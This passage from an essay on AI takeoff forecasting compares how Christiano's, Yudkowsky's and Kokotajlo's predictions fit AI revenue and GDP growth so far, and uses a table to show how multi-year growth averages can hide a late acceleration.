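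In both cases, growth in the first year looks ordinary. An economy growing by 3% could be five years from doubling every year. The US isn't necessarily on this path, although AI companies' revenue is around half of 1% of GDP. Today's AI is a long way from replacing people perfectly, and its revenue may not keep tripling. But 3% growth is consistent with both this path and one where AI never does much.

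### Which prediction fits events so far

Christiano has been right about AI revenue. In early 2023 he guessed that large general AI systems would bring in around $1 billion that year, and if press reports are right, annual revenue is now more than a hundred times higher. He argued that such growth should count against a fast takeoff. Someone who expects AI to matter little to the economy until the last moment might have guessed that its annual revenue just before takeoff would be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion. If each tenfold step in that range was equally likely, revenue above $100 billion rules out two-thirds of the possibilities.

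One critic replied that the fast view implies nothing about revenue from AI that isn't yet AGI. That is fair, but it also means that revenue can't support the fast view. Revenue growth so far does count against the idea that a small team would build AGI before AI became a big business.

Christiano's prediction about *output* is still untested, and if the shortest timelines are right, little time remains for it to come true. World output grows by about 3% a year. If AI made it double within a single year starting in 2031, the prediction would require a four-year doubling to begin by 2027, with growth averaging 19% a year. So it is hard to believe both that AI will transform the economy by the early 2030s and that a long period of visibly faster growth will come first. Karpathy's longer timeline leaves room for both.

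Yudkowsky was right that growth would stay ordinary while AI improved a great deal, but everyone else's predictions also fit what has happened so far. His distinctive claim is about how this period ends, and growth figures won't show whether it is right until it is too late to matter.

Kokotajlo's view fits the evidence best, partly because he claims the least. AI has gone from writing passable paragraphs in 2020 to doing hours of expert software work, yet the effect is barely visible in the productivity figures. Anyone tracking AI's progress through GDP over those six years would have missed most of it.

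### How averages hide an acceleration

Even after growth starts to speed up, an average over several years may barely show it. The table assumes growth of 2% for four years and a different rate in the fifth.

| Growth in the fifth year | Five-year average |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 8.7% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 7.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.3% a year from 2025 to 2029 if AI progressed rapidly. That could mean steady growth of 3.3%, or 2% for four years and then 8.7% in 2029. The economy would be the same size at the end of 2029 either way, but the difference would matter to someone planning for 2030.

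Growth figures for shorter periods are of limited help because they are noisy. American growth rose from 2.2% to 4.3% between two quarters of 2026, and the first estimate for the later quarter was off by 0.9 points. If AI began adding one point to growth, economists would probably need a year or more of data to be confident of it. Growth could rise a lot in that time. In the example where AI output triples every year, growth averages 4.5% over the five years ending in year 3, but it is 10% in year 3 itself and 24% in year 4.
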